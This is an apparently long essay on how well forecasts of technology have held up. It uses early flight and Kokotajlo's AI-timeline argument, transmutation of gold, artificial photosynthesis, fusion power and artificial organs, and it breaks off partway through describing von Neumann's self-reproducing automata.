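The French aviator Ferdinand Ferber gave rough figures for the Wrights' machine, the Flyer, in a letter quoted in the notes to Chanute's *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*. He put the weight at 339 kg, the engine at 12 horsepower and the distance at 266 metres in 59 seconds, against a wind of 10 metres per second. Ferber had the news second-hand and got some of it wrong. For example, he thought all four flights had covered the same distance.

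The Flyer moved over the ground at 4.5 metres per second into a headwind of about 10, so its speed through the air was about 14.5. It weighed about 3,320 newtons. Chanute's best glider, a biplane of similar build, came down about one foot for every six it travelled, which gives a lift-to-drag ratio of about 6. If the Flyer had the same ratio, it needed 3,320 × 14.5 ÷ 6, or about 8,000 watts (nearly 11 horsepower).

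The Wright engine produced 12 horsepower, but propellers waste some of an engine's power. If the Wrights' propellers wasted a quarter, only 9 horsepower pushed the machine forward, and the Flyer needed a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 7 to stay up. With Chanute's ratio, it would have needed an engine of more than 14 horsepower. The brothers' wind tunnel work therefore let them fly with a weaker engine.

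Ferber wrote that the achievement was not as grand as he had feared. It was little more than a demonstration. Practical use began to look possible in 1905, when the Wrights flew an improved machine for over half an hour.

### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses this history to argue against a common reason for thinking advanced AI is far away. He imagines an argument in the late 1800s between two characters, Shorty and Longs. Shorty expects flying machines within a few years of engines matching the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Longs replies that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing, and that evolution needed an enormous number of generations to produce these abilities.

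Kokotajlo guessed that the power-to-weight ratio of engines determined when people would fly. He checked the Wright engine, found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle, and hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. The resulting graph shows engines improving over time and reaching the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flight. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but that engines determined the decade in which it was invented. He calls power-to-weight the key variable, a term he doesn't define but seems to use for a measurable quantity that, once high enough, leaves only problems that people can solve within a few years.

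The graph relies on limited data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines. Many of the steam figures include the weight of a whole locomotive, and the line for bird muscle comes from a single species. Kokotajlo thinks these problems don't change the overall picture, even if other birds' muscles are half or twice as powerful.

He concludes more broadly that the complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency of the brain are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. Even if a simple artificial network ten times the size of a brain could do everything a brain does, evolution would still have produced the intricate brain we have. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth harder, while clever refinements can evolve easily because selection acts on millions of animals anyway. If we would see a complicated brain whether or not the complication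 is necessary, seeing one is very little evidence that it is. The *Times* editorial made the mistake he describes by treating the long evolution of birds as a measure of how long engineers would need.

Kokotajlo leaves room for the objection that brains have some property machines lack, but whoever makes it must show that AI needs the property and that engineers won't find a way to produce it soon after machines have the necessary size and training. A sceptic of flight in 1895 might have pointed to birds' energy efficiency and their control. Aeroplanes turned out to need only control, and Kokotajlo says that problem wasn't hard enough to delay them for long.

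An objector could pass this test. Kokotajlo sketched an argument that AI must be able to learn from small amounts of data to do the most important jobs, and that even decades of research and much larger networks would not give it that ability. He called this a good argument, though he had not checked its premises and suspected that some were false.

### Engines or control

The engines of the period support Kokotajlo's argument less clearly than his graph suggests. In 1903, the Wright engine weighed about 180 pounds, and the 52-horsepower petrol engine in Langley's full-size machine weighed about 207 pounds with its cooling water.

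| Source of power | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Giffard's steam engine, 1852 | 11 |
| Langley's model steam engine and boiler, without water, 1896 | about 235 |
| Wright engine, 1903 | about 110 |
| Langley's full-size engine, 1903 | about 410 |
| Muscle | roughly 200 |

Langley's big engine produced nearly four times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' and twice as much as muscle, yet his machine went straight into the river. Langley blamed the launching gear, and later engineers suspected that the wings were too weak. Either way, the machine failed despite having plenty of power. The Wrights flew with barely enough because they had better wings and a pilot who could control the machine.

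A lack of engines also can't explain why nobody had a fully controllable glider before 1902, since gliders don't need engines. The best explanation for the timing may be that promising engines attracted people to the problem of flight. Chanute returned to it when motors had become nearly as light for their power as birds, and he went straight to work on stability. If he was typical, engines influenced the date of the first flight even though control was the last problem solved.

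The problem of control did not delay powered flight by decades, which is Kokotajlo's standard for a long delay. Langley needed about three years to turn a powerful model aircraft into one that flew, and the Wrights took four years to get from their first experiments with a kite to the Flyer. In 1906 the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont flew 220 metres in Paris in a clumsy machine with a 50-horsepower engine. If the Wrights had stayed in the bicycle trade, someone else would probably have flown before 1910.

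Kokotajlo explains this by saying that extra power makes a workable design easier to find. Leonardo's machine would not have flown even with a hundred times the power, but an engineer with such an engine could have used a much cruder design than the Wrights did. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and its weight slung low for balance. He later admitted that this was a mistake, because slinging the weight low does not keep such a craft upright, and it would have needed active control. Modern four-rotor drones do fly with a simple design and plenty of power, but they rely on a computer that adjusts their motors many times a second.

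An aircraft needs less power for level flight if it has a better lift-to-drag ratio or flies more slowly, so there is nothing special about the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel, although Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle has only about a tenth of the power of bird muscle for its weight. Modern materials and very large wings made up the difference. In 1890 it was sensible to wait for engines as good as bird muscle, because the best wings anyone could hope to build were about as good as a bird's. If wings or materials had improved sooner, less powerful engines would have been enough.

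### From one key quantity to another

It is easy to pick out a key quantity once we know the outcome. Kokotajlo has a partial defence, because he chose power-to-weight before he looked at the data, though he already knew when the Wrights flew. Chanute's article is better evidence, because he compared motors with birds before anyone had flown and said that progress would be rapid once somebody had solved the problem of stability. But Newcomb and the *Times* were just as sure that the strength of materials was what mattered, so a reader in 1901 would have had to decide which of them to believe.

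That reader could at least have used physics to check. The relation between power, weight and speed explains why a light engine matters and roughly how light it must be. For AI, Kokotajlo proposes neural network size and training length as the key quantities, but he acknowledges that he has not argued for this choice. Nobody has a comparable equation for how much of either is enough for human-level intelligence.

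Kokotajlo calls flight "weak evidence" that AI will arrive once machines match the brain in size and training. He would like someone to study many inventions that have an obvious counterpart in nature, and says that if flight proved typical, the evidence would be strong. We can't judge whether flight is typical from one success, particularly one that people remember because it succeeded.

Flight may also have been unusually easy to copy. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved once. This is only indirect evidence about how hard each is to engineer, since no animal has wheels and people make them easily. But the variety of flying animals gave inventors a clue about what flight requires. Bats fly without feathers and insects fly without bones, so neither is essential. We can't use the same method to find out which features of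 the human brain a machine could do without, because we have only one species to examine.

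## Gold, artificial photosynthesis and fusion power

People who thought in 1900 that flight was close were nearly right about the date. Forecasters have done much worse with artificial gold, fuel made from sunlight and fusion power. Laboratories have shown that all three are possible, as predicted, but the predicted dates passed without a usable product. At the end of 2026 we still mine our gold, and no artificial leaf or fusion plant supplies the public with energy.

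### Gold

The World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* credits Thomas Edison with predicting in 1911 that it would be "an easy matter" to turn a truckload of iron bars into gold, but he probably never said it. Gizmodo's *Edison’s Predictions for the Year 2011 (1911)* reproduces the original article, from the *Miami Metropolis* of 20 June 1911, where the sentence is outside the quotation marks. The newspaper does quote Edison as saying that gold has "but a few years to live" and that people are on the verge of learning to turn one metal into another.

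Open Culture's *Thomas Edison Predicts What the World Will Look Like in 2011* (2015) traces these predictions to an interview in *Cosmopolitan*, Edison's *The Wonderful New World Ahead of Us* (1911). According to a summary from the time, the Taranaki Daily News' *When Gold Will Be Dirt* (1911), Edison said in the interview that transmutation was certain to come "sooner or later", so he was claiming only that it was possible. He was bolder in conversation, according to Papers Past's *A Vision of the Future*, a newspaper report of his voyage to England. It reports that he told fellow passengers the discovery was "bound to come soon" and might arrive the next day.

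Edison believed that all metals were much the same matter combined in different proportions, so making gold only required finding the right proportions. The alchemists had made a similar mistake. They thought lead and gold were compounds, which chemistry can change, but both are elements, as Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* explains. An atom is gold if its nucleus has 79 protons. Chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons around the nucleus and involve a few electronvolts of energy per atom. Knocking one neutron out of a nucleus usually takes six to nine million electronvolts, according to *Scalable Chrysopoeia via (n, 2n) Reactions Driven by Deuterium-Tritium Fusion Neutrons* (Rutkowski, Harter and Parisi, 2025). Furnaces and acids supply far too little energy to do this. Nature makes gold in events such as collisions between neutron stars.

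Physicists learned to supply the energy with particle accelerators. At Harvard in 1941, Sherr, Bainbridge and Anderson bombarded mercury, which has 80 protons, with fast neutrons. Their results were consistent with the production of mercury-197, a radioactive form that decays into ordinary gold, according to the US National Nuclear Data Center. In 1980 a team at Berkeley fired carbon and neon nuclei at bismuth and knocked four protons out of some of its atoms. They made so little gold that they could identify only the radioactive kinds, by following their decay for a year. Glenn Seaborg, the senior scientist, estimated that gold made this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce, when the market price was about $560.

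The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, makes gold as a by-product. When two fast lead nuclei narrowly miss each other, the electromagnetic field of one can knock protons out of the other, and a lead nucleus that loses three protons becomes gold. Gibney (2025) reports that physicists had already observed lead turning into gold at an older CERN accelerator between 2002 and 2004. The ALICE Collaboration (2024), in *Proton emission in ultraperipheral Pb–Pb collisions at √sNN=5.02 TeV*, measured how often nuclei lose one, two or three protons. Based on these measurements, CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* gives a total of about 86 billion gold nuclei for 2015 to 2018. Together they weighed 29 picograms (29 trillionths of a gram), and each broke up almost at once when it hit the machine.

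In October 2026 the San Francisco company Marathon Fusion said that it had turned mercury into stable gold at ten times CERN's rate. It didn't disclose the amount (Hindustan Times, *San Francisco startup Marathon Fusion claims it has turned mercury into gold*), and the result still needs independent confirmation (Business Today, *Mercury to gold*). If the company means ten times CERN's peak of 89,000 nuclei per second, that rate would produce about nine billionths of a gram in a year of continuous running. Rutkowski and colleagues, who work for the company, calculate from a simulation that a fusion power plant with a layer of mercury around its core could make about two tonnes of gold a year for each gigawatt of heat, but nobody has built this kind of plant.

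Edison was therefore right that people would make gold, although he was wrong about the method and about the price.

### Artificial photosynthesis

In 1912 the Italian chemist Giacomo Ciamician wrote in *Science* that "forests of glass tubes" would spread over arid lands and carry out the chemical processes that had been the secret of plants. He expected industry to get more out of these processes than nature does, because "nature is not in a hurry and mankind is". He gave no date but urged industry to start at once. *Will artificial photosynthesis ever see the light of day?*, published by SPIE, the international society for optics, quotes the passage and describes what chemists have done since.

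Most work has gone into the step in which sunlight splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. A device that does this needs a light absorber, usually a semiconductor, to separate positive and negative charges. Catalysts on the absorber's two sides use these charges to make oxygen and hydrogen, and a liquid electrolyte carries charged particles between the sides. The device also has to keep the gases apart, because they can recombine or explode.

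Each part makes the others harder to design. The reaction that produces oxygen makes the surrounding water acidic, while the one that produces hydrogen makes it basic, and many good light absorbers corrode in either. Light damages leaves too, but they keep replacing the damaged protein. Most artificial devices can't repair themselves, so they tend to be efficient or durable, but not both.

Akira Fujishima and Kenichi Honda split water with light at the University of Tokyo in 1972. Three years later, Fujishima's improved device stored 0.4% of the sunlight's energy as hydrogen. In 1998 John Turner, of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, reached 12.4% with a cell that cost an estimated $10,000 per square centimetre and lasted 20 hours. At that efficiency, a square centimetre of the cell in ordinary full sunlight would store about a quarter of a watt-hour as hydrogen over its lifetime,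 less than a hundredth of the energy in a laptop battery.

Daniel Nocera of MIT tried to make artificial photosynthesis cheaper. In 2011 he presented a device made mostly from silicon, cobalt and nickel that split water at about 2.5% efficiency, and he imagined homes in poor countries running on its hydrogen. He founded a company to develop the device, but it proved too expensive to deploy, and the company turned to batteries.

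Plants are not hard to beat on efficiency alone. Crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, and plant physiologists estimate that the theoretical maximum is around 4.6% for plants such as wheat and 6% for plants such as maize. Turner's cell had exceeded both limits by 1998. But it made only hydrogen, whereas a plant turns carbon dioxide into sugar, grows from a seed and lives for months or years.

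More recent devices show the same conflict between efficiency and lifetime. In 2021 a Japanese team reported that 100 square metres of panels coated with a light-absorbing powder had run outdoors for several months but stored at most 0.76% of the energy in sunlight. In 2023 researchers at Rice University reported a cell that was 20.8% efficient but lost 40% of its performance in 102 hours.

The most successful approach has been to use separate machines to capture sunlight and make fuel. A solar panel that converts 22% of sunlight, wired to an electrolyser that stores 65% of the electricity as hydrogen, has an overall efficiency of about 14%. The panel stays dry behind glass and lasts for 25 years or more, and the electrolyser can run for tens of thousands of hours. In 2016, a Stanford team used expensive solar cells and concentrated light to reach 30% over 48 hours. Industry can combine the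 hydrogen with carbon dioxide to make liquid fuel. Such a system replicates the function of a leaf, and people can buy all the parts. Its hydrogen still generally costs more than hydrogen from natural gas, which is why Ciamician's industrial colonies haven't appeared.

Some forecasts in this field were accurate. In 2011 Nathan Lewis, the founding director of the Joint Center for Artificial Photosynthesis, a US research centre, predicted working prototypes within five years. In 2015 the centre announced a prototype, a one-centimetre cell that was 10% efficient and lasted more than 40 hours. The US Department of Energy then cut the centre's funding by 40% and told it to work on the harder problem of making liquid fuels directly from carbon dioxide. Jillian Dempsey, the deputy director of a successor project, declined to promise liquid solar fuels within ten years and hoped only that the field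 would by then be ready to start turning its science into technology.

### Why a fusion reactor can't copy the Sun

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. In 1920 the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington guessed that stars were powered by energy from inside the atom, and said that he and his colleagues sometimes dreamed of putting it to human use. Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking, recounts this in its history of fusion forecasts. The stars prove that fusion can release energy steadily for billions of years, but a power station built like a star would be useless.

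The Sun produces only about 280 watts per cubic metre at its centre, comparable to a compost heap. It shines so brightly because it is enormous. A power station that supplies a gigawatt of electricity needs about three gigawatts of heat. Producing that much heat would take more than ten million cubic metres of the Sun's core, or a cube about 220 metres on each side.

The Sun burns slowly because its fuel is ordinary hydrogen, whose nucleus is a single proton. Two protons can fuse only if one of them turns into a neutron as they meet, which is so rare that a typical proton in the core takes billions of years to fuse. Engineers instead use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen that already contain neutrons. These fuse far more readily, but the fuel has to be hotter than the Sun's core. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, gives about 14 million kelvin for the core and 40 million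 for deuterium and tritium to fuse, and most reactor designs aim for well over 100 million.

Tritium is extremely rare in nature, so a fusion power plant would have to make its own. Rutkowski and colleagues put the amount at 56 kg a year for each gigawatt of heat. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, which can make a new tritium nucleus if it hits lithium-6. But the reactor walls absorb some neutrons, and tritium decays. The plant therefore needs a surrounding layer of a material such as beryllium or lead, in which a fast neutron can knock a second one out of a nucleus. No reactor has yet made its own tritium this way.

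### How hot, how dense and for how long

At fusion temperatures the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles. A plasma of deuterium and tritium can keep itself hot if the fusion reactions heat it as fast as it loses heat. Only a fifth of the energy from each reaction helps, because the neutron carries the rest straight out of the plasma. The condition for the plasma to heat itself is:

n² ÷ 4 × R × E ≥ 3nT ÷ τ

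The left side is the heating. Here n is the number of fuel nuclei per cubic metre, R measures how readily they react at a given temperature, and E is the 3.5 million electronvolts that stay in the plasma. The right side is the heat loss. T is the temperature, expressed as an energy, and τ is the confinement time, the plasma's heat content divided by the rate at which it loses heat. Rearranging gives:

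n × T × τ ≥ 12T² ÷ (R × E)

The left side is now the triple product of density, temperature and confinement time. The right side depends only on temperature and is lowest at around 14 kiloelectronvolts (keV), or 160 million degrees. At that temperature, the triple product must reach about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. For example, 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre at 15 keV would need a confinement time of two seconds.

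A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds plasma in a magnetic field, is designed to meet this condition by confining a plasma far thinner than air for seconds. Laser fusion uses a tiny amount of fuel at enormous density, which burns in a fraction of a billionth of a second before it flies apart.

By the late 1990s the Japanese tokamak JT-60 had reached a triple product of about 1.5 × 10²¹, half the minimum. As Fumento explains, its experiments used only deuterium. Some accounts claimed that it produced five watts for every four it consumed, but this was a calculation of what it would have done with tritium in its fuel.

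### What people promised

On 24 March 1951 Juan Perón, the president of Argentina, announced that his country had achieved controlled thermonuclear reactions. He expected to sell the energy in bottles, but he cancelled the programme a year later, when the results proved fraudulent. Falsely reporting a demonstration is worse than missing a deadline, and the episode also shows how little outsiders could check.

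In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over the first United Nations conference on peaceful atomic energy, predicted that somebody would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner within two decades. He evidently meant a source of power, because he added that the world's energy problems would then be solved forever. That forecast remains unfulfilled more than fifty years after its deadline. His prediction was correct only in the literal sense, since several laboratories had produced controlled fusion reactions by 1975, and the American company KMS Fusion had done it with lasers in 1974.

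British scientists announced in January 1958 that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell, had probably achieved fusion. Their director, Sir John Cockcroft, said he was 90% certain. They withdrew the claim within months. Unlike Perón's scientists, they had made an honest mistake. ZETA had produced neutrons, as fusion does, but they came from a small number of particles that instabilities had accelerated, and the plasma as a whole was too cold.

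David Rose, a nuclear engineer at MIT, was more cautious in February 1968. Temming, in *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, reprints his forecast that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, between about 1993 and 2003. Even the later date passed more than twenty years ago. In 1980 the US Congress made it a national goal by law to operate a demonstration plant around 2000, and that date passed too.

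Ed Moses directed the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. In a 2010 talk at Long Now, he said that a power plant based on its method could produce "clean fusion power this decade". NIF hadn't yet achieved ignition, the point at which fusion in the fuel sustains itself. The laboratory's target for ignition was first 2010 and then 2012. In 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin promised a test reactor within a year, a prototype within five and a working device within ten. Ian Hutchinson, a fusion physicist at MIT, called the plan purely speculative, and the ten years ended without a reactor.

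The pessimists also made mistakes. Stephen Bodner, a physicist who had worked on laser fusion at Livermore, published a paper in 1995 predicting that NIF wouldn't achieve ignition. He seemed to be right until 2022, when it did. As late as 2016, the US Department of Energy wrote that the question was whether, not when, NIF could ignite its fuel in its existing configuration.

### Ignition, and the energy a whole plant needs

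NIF aims 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The walls give off X-rays, which blast away the outer shell of a capsule inside and drive the rest inward, compressing the deuterium and tritium in the middle. On 5 December 2022 this produced more fusion energy than the lasers had delivered. OKDIARIO's *California fires the world’s largest energy laser at a target smaller than an eraser* gives the figures for that shot and the April 2025 record, and reports that NIF had achieved ignition ten times by October 2025.

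Target gain is the fusion energy divided by the laser energy that reaches the target. It leaves out the electricity needed to run the lasers, about 300 megajoules for each shot.

| Shot | Laser energy (MJ) | Fusion energy (MJ) | Target gain | Fusion energy as a share of electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.8 | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.005% |
| December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 | 1% |
| April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 3% |

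Fusion energy arrives as heat and fast neutrons, and a power plant would lose more than half of it in turning it into electricity. For a laser plant:

electricity out ÷ electricity in = laser efficiency × target gain × generating efficiency

NIF's lasers turn about 0.7% of the electricity they use into light on the target. With the record target gain of 4.1 and a generating efficiency of 40%, a power plant using these lasers would return about 1% of the electricity it used. Newer kinds of laser might reach 10% efficiency. A plant with those would need a target gain of 25 to break even, and about 100 to sell three-quarters of the electricity it generated. It would also have to fire between 5 and 20 times a second. At ten shots a second, it would use 864,000 targets a day, each with a capsule made to very fine tolerances.

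In 2010 the inventor Danny Hillis bet that by the end of 2020 a fusion experiment would produce more "harnessable energy than was used to ignite it". Long Now, which he co-founded, treats the 2022 shot as the event he predicted, two years late. That is fair if we count only the energy in the laser light, but no fusion experiment has yet produced more energy than the electricity it used.

NIF has kept improving without a much stronger laser. The carbon shell of its capsule contains some tungsten, which shields the fuel from heating too early. In the older design, the tungsten sat in a layer with sharp edges, and simulations suggested that these edges made the shell mix with the fuel and cool it. A Russian news report, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026), describes a capsule in which the tungsten concentration rises and falls gradually. In two shots,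 it yielded up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old design. One shot produced 8.6 megajoules, equal to the April 2025 record.

NIF's main purpose is to help maintain American nuclear weapons without test explosions, and it was not designed as a power station. Qubit's Hungarian report *A Földön valaha látott legfényesebb röntgensugarakat sikerült előállítani egy amerikai fúziós kísérletben* (2026) describes an experiment in which scientists cut windows in the metal cylinder so that X-rays could escape and strike test materials. The fuel still ignited, at about 144 million degrees, roughly ten times the temperature of the Sun's core.

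Magnetic fusion machines have not reached a gain of one. The best result came from JET, a European tokamak in England, which produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating in 1997, a gain of 0.67. That figure does not count the electricity used by the magnets.

### The dates now on offer

ITER, an international tokamak under construction in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. Its builders originally expected a plasma in 2020 and full fusion in 2023. By 2017 they had moved these dates to 2025 and 2035, and the estimated cost had quadrupled to €20 billion. The schedule ITER announced in 2024 puts the start of research in 2034 and the first experiments with deuterium and tritium in 2039, sixteen years after the original date for full fusion.

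Private companies promise fusion power sooner. Helion, an American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which grew out of MIT, announced in 2024 that it would build a power plant in Virginia and aimed to have it running in the early 2030s. Neither company had shown a net energy gain when it made its announcement.

Other companies are at an earlier stage. Inertia Enterprises (2026) has raised $450 million to turn NIF's method into a power plant, and in April 2026 it licensed nearly 200 patents from Livermore. NNSA (2026), the US nuclear weapons agency, reported in August that Pacific Fusion had broken ground on a research and manufacturing campus in New Mexico. The same month, the Californian company Fuse claimed the highest neutron yield of any fusion company, 1.27 trillion neutrons in one shot (Proctor, 2026). Even if every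 neutron came from deuterium fusing with tritium, that shot released less than four joules, and NIF's record is more than two million times as large.

A low yield gives little support to a company's predicted date, but it doesn't mean the design will fail, since an early machine may test only one part of it.

### Whether money explains the delay

Supporters of fusion often reply that it stayed thirty years away because governments didn't spend the billions of dollars it needed. A 1976 plan by the US Energy Research and Development Administration supports them. Under the plan, the most generous funding would lead to a demonstration plant in 1990, and slower programmes would lead to one in 1993, 1998 or 2005. A programme kept at the existing level of funding might never build one. Interest in new sources of energy faded after the oil crises, and US spending soon fell below what even the 2005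 date required.

This is a good defence of the 1976 plan, because its authors stated the condition before anyone knew the outcome. They predicted what would happen with little money, and so far they have been right. Their forecast that larger budgets would produce a plant on time is untested, because the plan never received those budgets, so it counts as neither a failure nor a success.

Lack of money doesn't excuse most of the other forecasts. More money would not have made Perón's results genuine or ZETA's plasma hot. Bhabha and Rose made their forecasts before the 1976 plan existed, and Rose's statement, as *Science News* reported it, mentions no budget. Anyone who gives a date without a condition is also forecasting how much governments will spend. If governments spend less, the forecast is wrong even if the physics behind it is sound. Hillis drew this lesson from his own bet, saying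 that progress in one area has to compete with everything else in the world.

NIF provides a better test because it received its funding. Its planners expected it to open in 2003 at a cost of $1 billion. It opened in 2009, after costing at least $4 billion, and reached ignition in 2022, ten years after its revised target. Between 2013 and 2025, the fusion energy from its best shots rose about 600-fold, while the laser energy rose by less than a sixth. The laboratory had not understood how its capsules behaved and needed years of experiments to find out. A larger budget might have paid for more shots and shortened the wait, but the original forecast was wrong about the physics as well as the cost.

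ITER also missed its deadlines and became several times more expensive. It is weaker evidence because some of its delays came from faulty parts and from dividing the work among many countries.

Fumento argues instead that fusion lacked funding because nobody needed it badly enough. Coal remained plentiful, and concern about global warming became widespread only decades after fusion research began. He may be right, but as with Clarke's "greatly enough", one could use this explanation to excuse any delay. To test it, we would need a period in which investors wanted fusion and paid for it.

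Fusion may have entered a period of ample funding. Private fusion companies had raised nearly $10 billion by mid-2025, according to their industry association, and several have named the year they expect to start selling electricity. If well-funded companies miss those dates too, it will be harder to blame the earlier failures on a lack of money alone.

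## Artificial organs, synthetic cells and copied brains

Attempts to copy living systems may be a better guide than fusion reactors to how hard it would be to copy a mind. A brain is a living organ that grew from a single cell and repairs itself, whereas a fusion reactor has to copy a process that physicists can describe in a few equations.

### The artificial heart and its deadline

In 1964 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used $581,000 from Congress to set up a programme to build an artificial heart that would fit entirely inside the body. Its advisers thought the remaining problems were "largely engineering in nature", according to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart*, and they wanted to manage the work like the space programme. They had some reason for optimism, because dialysis machines already did part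 of the kidneys' work and surgeons had used heart-lung machines since 1953 to keep patients alive during operations.

According to Caplan and Zink's *Artificial Hearts and Cardiac Assist Devices*, the goal was to test a total artificial heart, which replaces both pumping chambers, in a human by 14 February 1970. CBS News describes an easier goal, to design such a heart by 1970.

In 1966 James Shannon, the director of the NIH, wrote that replacing the whole heart was not feasible at the time and that the effort would take money from other ways of treating heart disease. His judgment held up, partly because he limited it to what was possible then.

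In April 1969, ten months before the deadline, the Houston surgeon Denton Cooley replaced a dying man's heart with an air-driven pump. Bagley (2026) recounts in *With "Real Momentum," Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter* that the pump kept him alive for 64 hours but destroyed his red blood cells, and that his kidneys failed. The patient died 32 hours after receiving a donor heart. Caplan and Zink count the goal as missed, because the power source and most of the device stayed outside the body and Cooley meant it only as a stopgap. Their reading is fairer than the literal one, under which the goal was met early, since the programme had set out to build a permanent heart that fitted inside the patient.

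No battery of the time could run such a heart for years, so two federal agencies tried plutonium. *Atomic hearts* (McKellar, 2016) describes a design in which 60 grams of plutonium gave off 33 watts of heat to drive a small engine and a pump. A rival team at the National Heart and Lung Institute was the first to test a plutonium-powered pump in an animal. In February 1972 it assisted a calf's heart for eight hours, until a tube kinked. The institute published a report of "substantial progress", which an official at the other agency called charlatanism. The institute then conceded that its engine overheated and that blood clotted in the pump. Fifteen calves had received the device by 1974, and they survived only hours.

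Fear of radiation and tight budgets helped to end both programmes by 1977. The calves suggest that the device was far from ready anyway.

### From the Jarvik-7 to an eight-year survivor

In December 1982 William DeVries, a surgeon at the University of Utah, implanted the Jarvik-7, the first artificial heart intended to be permanent, in a retired dentist named Barney Clark. A console the size of a refrigerator drove it with compressed air. Clark lived for 112 days, needed three more operations and asked more than once to have the machine turned off. Four other people received a permanent Jarvik-7. *The Total Artificial Heart* (Masarone, Gravino and colleagues, 2025) reports that they lived for 620, 488, 229 and 11 days, and calls the implants surgical successes but not clinical ones.

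Forecasters then became more careful. In 1988 Claude Lenfant, who ran the federal programme, said a fully implantable heart was at least ten years away. In 1991 the Institute of Medicine predicted a reliable left-ventricular assist device by the late 1990s and a total artificial heart by about 2005. An assist device leaves the heart in place and helps the left ventricle, the chamber that does most of the pumping.

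The first of these predictions came true. US regulators approved a heart assist device in 1994, and some patients have since lived for more than ten years on a single pump. The second came true only as a demonstration. Surgeons first implanted the AbioCor, a total artificial heart with no tubes or wires through the skin, in 2001, and US regulators approved it in 2006. It left the market because of complications, including blood clots that caused strokes.

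The SynCardia, a descendant of the Jarvik-7, reached practical use as a way to keep people alive until a donor heart arrives. In its main trial, 79% of patients survived to a transplant, against 46% of a comparison group. More than 2,100 people have received one. But it still needs air hoses through the chest wall, and in an analysis of 299 patients that Masarone and colleagues cite, one-year survival was 42%.

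The longest anyone has lived on a total artificial heart is about eight years, according to Picard Medical, the SynCardia's manufacturer. *Picard Celebrates Patient Living a World-Record of Over Eight Years* (2025) gives the figure as 2,900 days, which is about three weeks short of the eight years in its title. Picard Medical (2026) repeated the claim of more than eight years in March and also announced that another patient had received a transplant after 1,636 days. These are extreme cases, and Bagley puts the average in months.

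Most of these hearts imitated a natural heartbeat. At 100 beats a minute, a heart beats more than 50 million times a year, and any membrane or valve that bends that often will eventually fail. Living muscle bends as often, but its cells keep replacing their worn proteins.

One way around the problem is to build a heart that doesn't beat. The BiVACOR heart has a single spinning rotor that magnets hold in place without contact, so it has no valves or bearings to wear out. William Cohn, the company's chief medical officer, told Bagley, "We never built an airplane with flapping wings," and said the rotor should last indefinitely. That is still a prediction, since the longest anyone had lived with the device by March 2025 was about 100 days, according to an account republished by the Texas Heart Institute. Two later patients in Australia died of bleeding in the brain, which an independent review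 did not attribute to the device.

Masarone and colleagues think an artificial heart that lasts indefinitely might arrive within ten years, which would be about 65 years after the first deadline.

### Why dialysis came first

The Dutch physician Willem Kolff built a working dialysis machine during the Second World War, and in 1945 it saved its first patient. Blood flows along one side of a thin membrane, with a salt solution on the other. Small waste molecules such as urea drift through the membrane because the solution contains none of them, while blood cells and proteins are too large to pass. In 1960 Belding Scribner, an American doctor, introduced a tube that could stay in a patient's arm between sessions. This made dialysis a long-term treatment, and some people have lived on it for decades.

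The artificial heart has taken much longer to develop than the dialysis machine, although pumping blood sounds simpler than cleaning it. This is mostly because of where and for how long each machine has to work. A dialysis machine stands beside the patient for a few hours at a time, and a nurse can fit a new filter before each session. Heart-lung machines pump blood well for the few hours of an operation, but a total artificial heart has to run inside the chest without a pause, and nobody can service it without surgery.

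The liver presents a different difficulty because it does so many jobs. It turns ammonia into urea, breaks down drugs, stores and releases sugar, and makes bile, clotting factors and albumin, the main protein in blood plasma. Many of the poisons that build up when it fails bind to albumin, so ordinary dialysis can't remove them. A machine called MARS draws them across the dialysis membrane by putting fresh albumin on the other side. In a trial of 189 patients that Rafael Bañares and colleagues published in 2013, 61% of those treated with MARS were alive after 28 days, compared with 59% of those who weren't.

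Other engineers have put living liver cells inside the machine to do the chemistry. In a trial of 203 people with severe alcoholic hepatitis, published in 2018, one such device did not improve survival overall. A transplanted piece of liver does work, and it grows to the size the patient needs.

### Machines that copy themselves

No artificial organ can make another. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the late 1940s what a machine would need in order to do so. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, which his colleague Arthur Burks completed and published in 1966, describes a machine with four parts: a constructor, a copier, a controller and a written description of the first three. It reproduces in three steps:

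1. The controller makes the constructor follow the description and build a new constructor, copier and controller.
2. The controller makes the copier duplicate the description without following it.
3. The controller puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.

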